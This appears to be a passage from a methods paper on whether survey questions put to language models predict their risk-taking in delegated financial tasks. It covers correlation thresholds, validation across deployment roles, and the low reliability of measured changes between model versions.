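If a survey item correlates with the task at 0.41, as in Bonn, the model that looks more cautious on the item will also be more cautious in the task 63 percent of the time. That is a weak basis for choosing between two models, and even a correlation of 0.8 raises the figure only to 80 percent. The item would still be useful for drawing up a shortlist. If a firm used it to pick the 10 most cautious of 100 models, those ten would average about 0.7 standard deviations more cautious in the task than all 100, and the firm could then test them properly. A correlation of 0.41 is nearly useless for predicting how much a given model will invest in shares, because it reduces the typical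 error by only 9 percent.

### Other contexts and later versions

Since context can change a model's preferences, a validation under one system prompt covers only that prompt. The study should repeat the items and tasks with the model deployed in several roles, such as shopping assistant, financial adviser and coding agent. If an item asked without a role predicts behaviour in all of them, firms can use it for general comparisons. If it predicts behaviour only when the question and the task share a system prompt, each firm has to ask it within its own product. An item that predicts behaviour in one deployment but correlates with it in the opposite direction in another is unsafe for general use, even if its average correlation is fairly high.

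Developers replace models every few months and sometimes change them without notice, so Lin asks researchers to record the version and the date of every query. For a firm that wants to monitor updates, though, a new version is more than a nuisance, because the *change* is what it wants to measure. Changes are harder to measure than levels. If an item has a reliability of 0.9 for each version, the scores of old and new versions correlate at 0.8 across models, and the spread is the same for both, the reliability of the difference is

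(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

Half of the variation in the measured changes would be noise, although the item is very reliable for comparing models.

To test whether the survey items can warn of changes in behaviour, researchers could keep the prediction rule fixed and wait for the next version of each model. Before running the delegated tasks, they would use the new version's answers to predict how its behaviour in them has changed. Missed changes should count for more than false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to a few extra test runs. If a model's share of risky orders doubles while its answers stay the same, the firm can't rely on the items and needs to rerun the tasks after every update.
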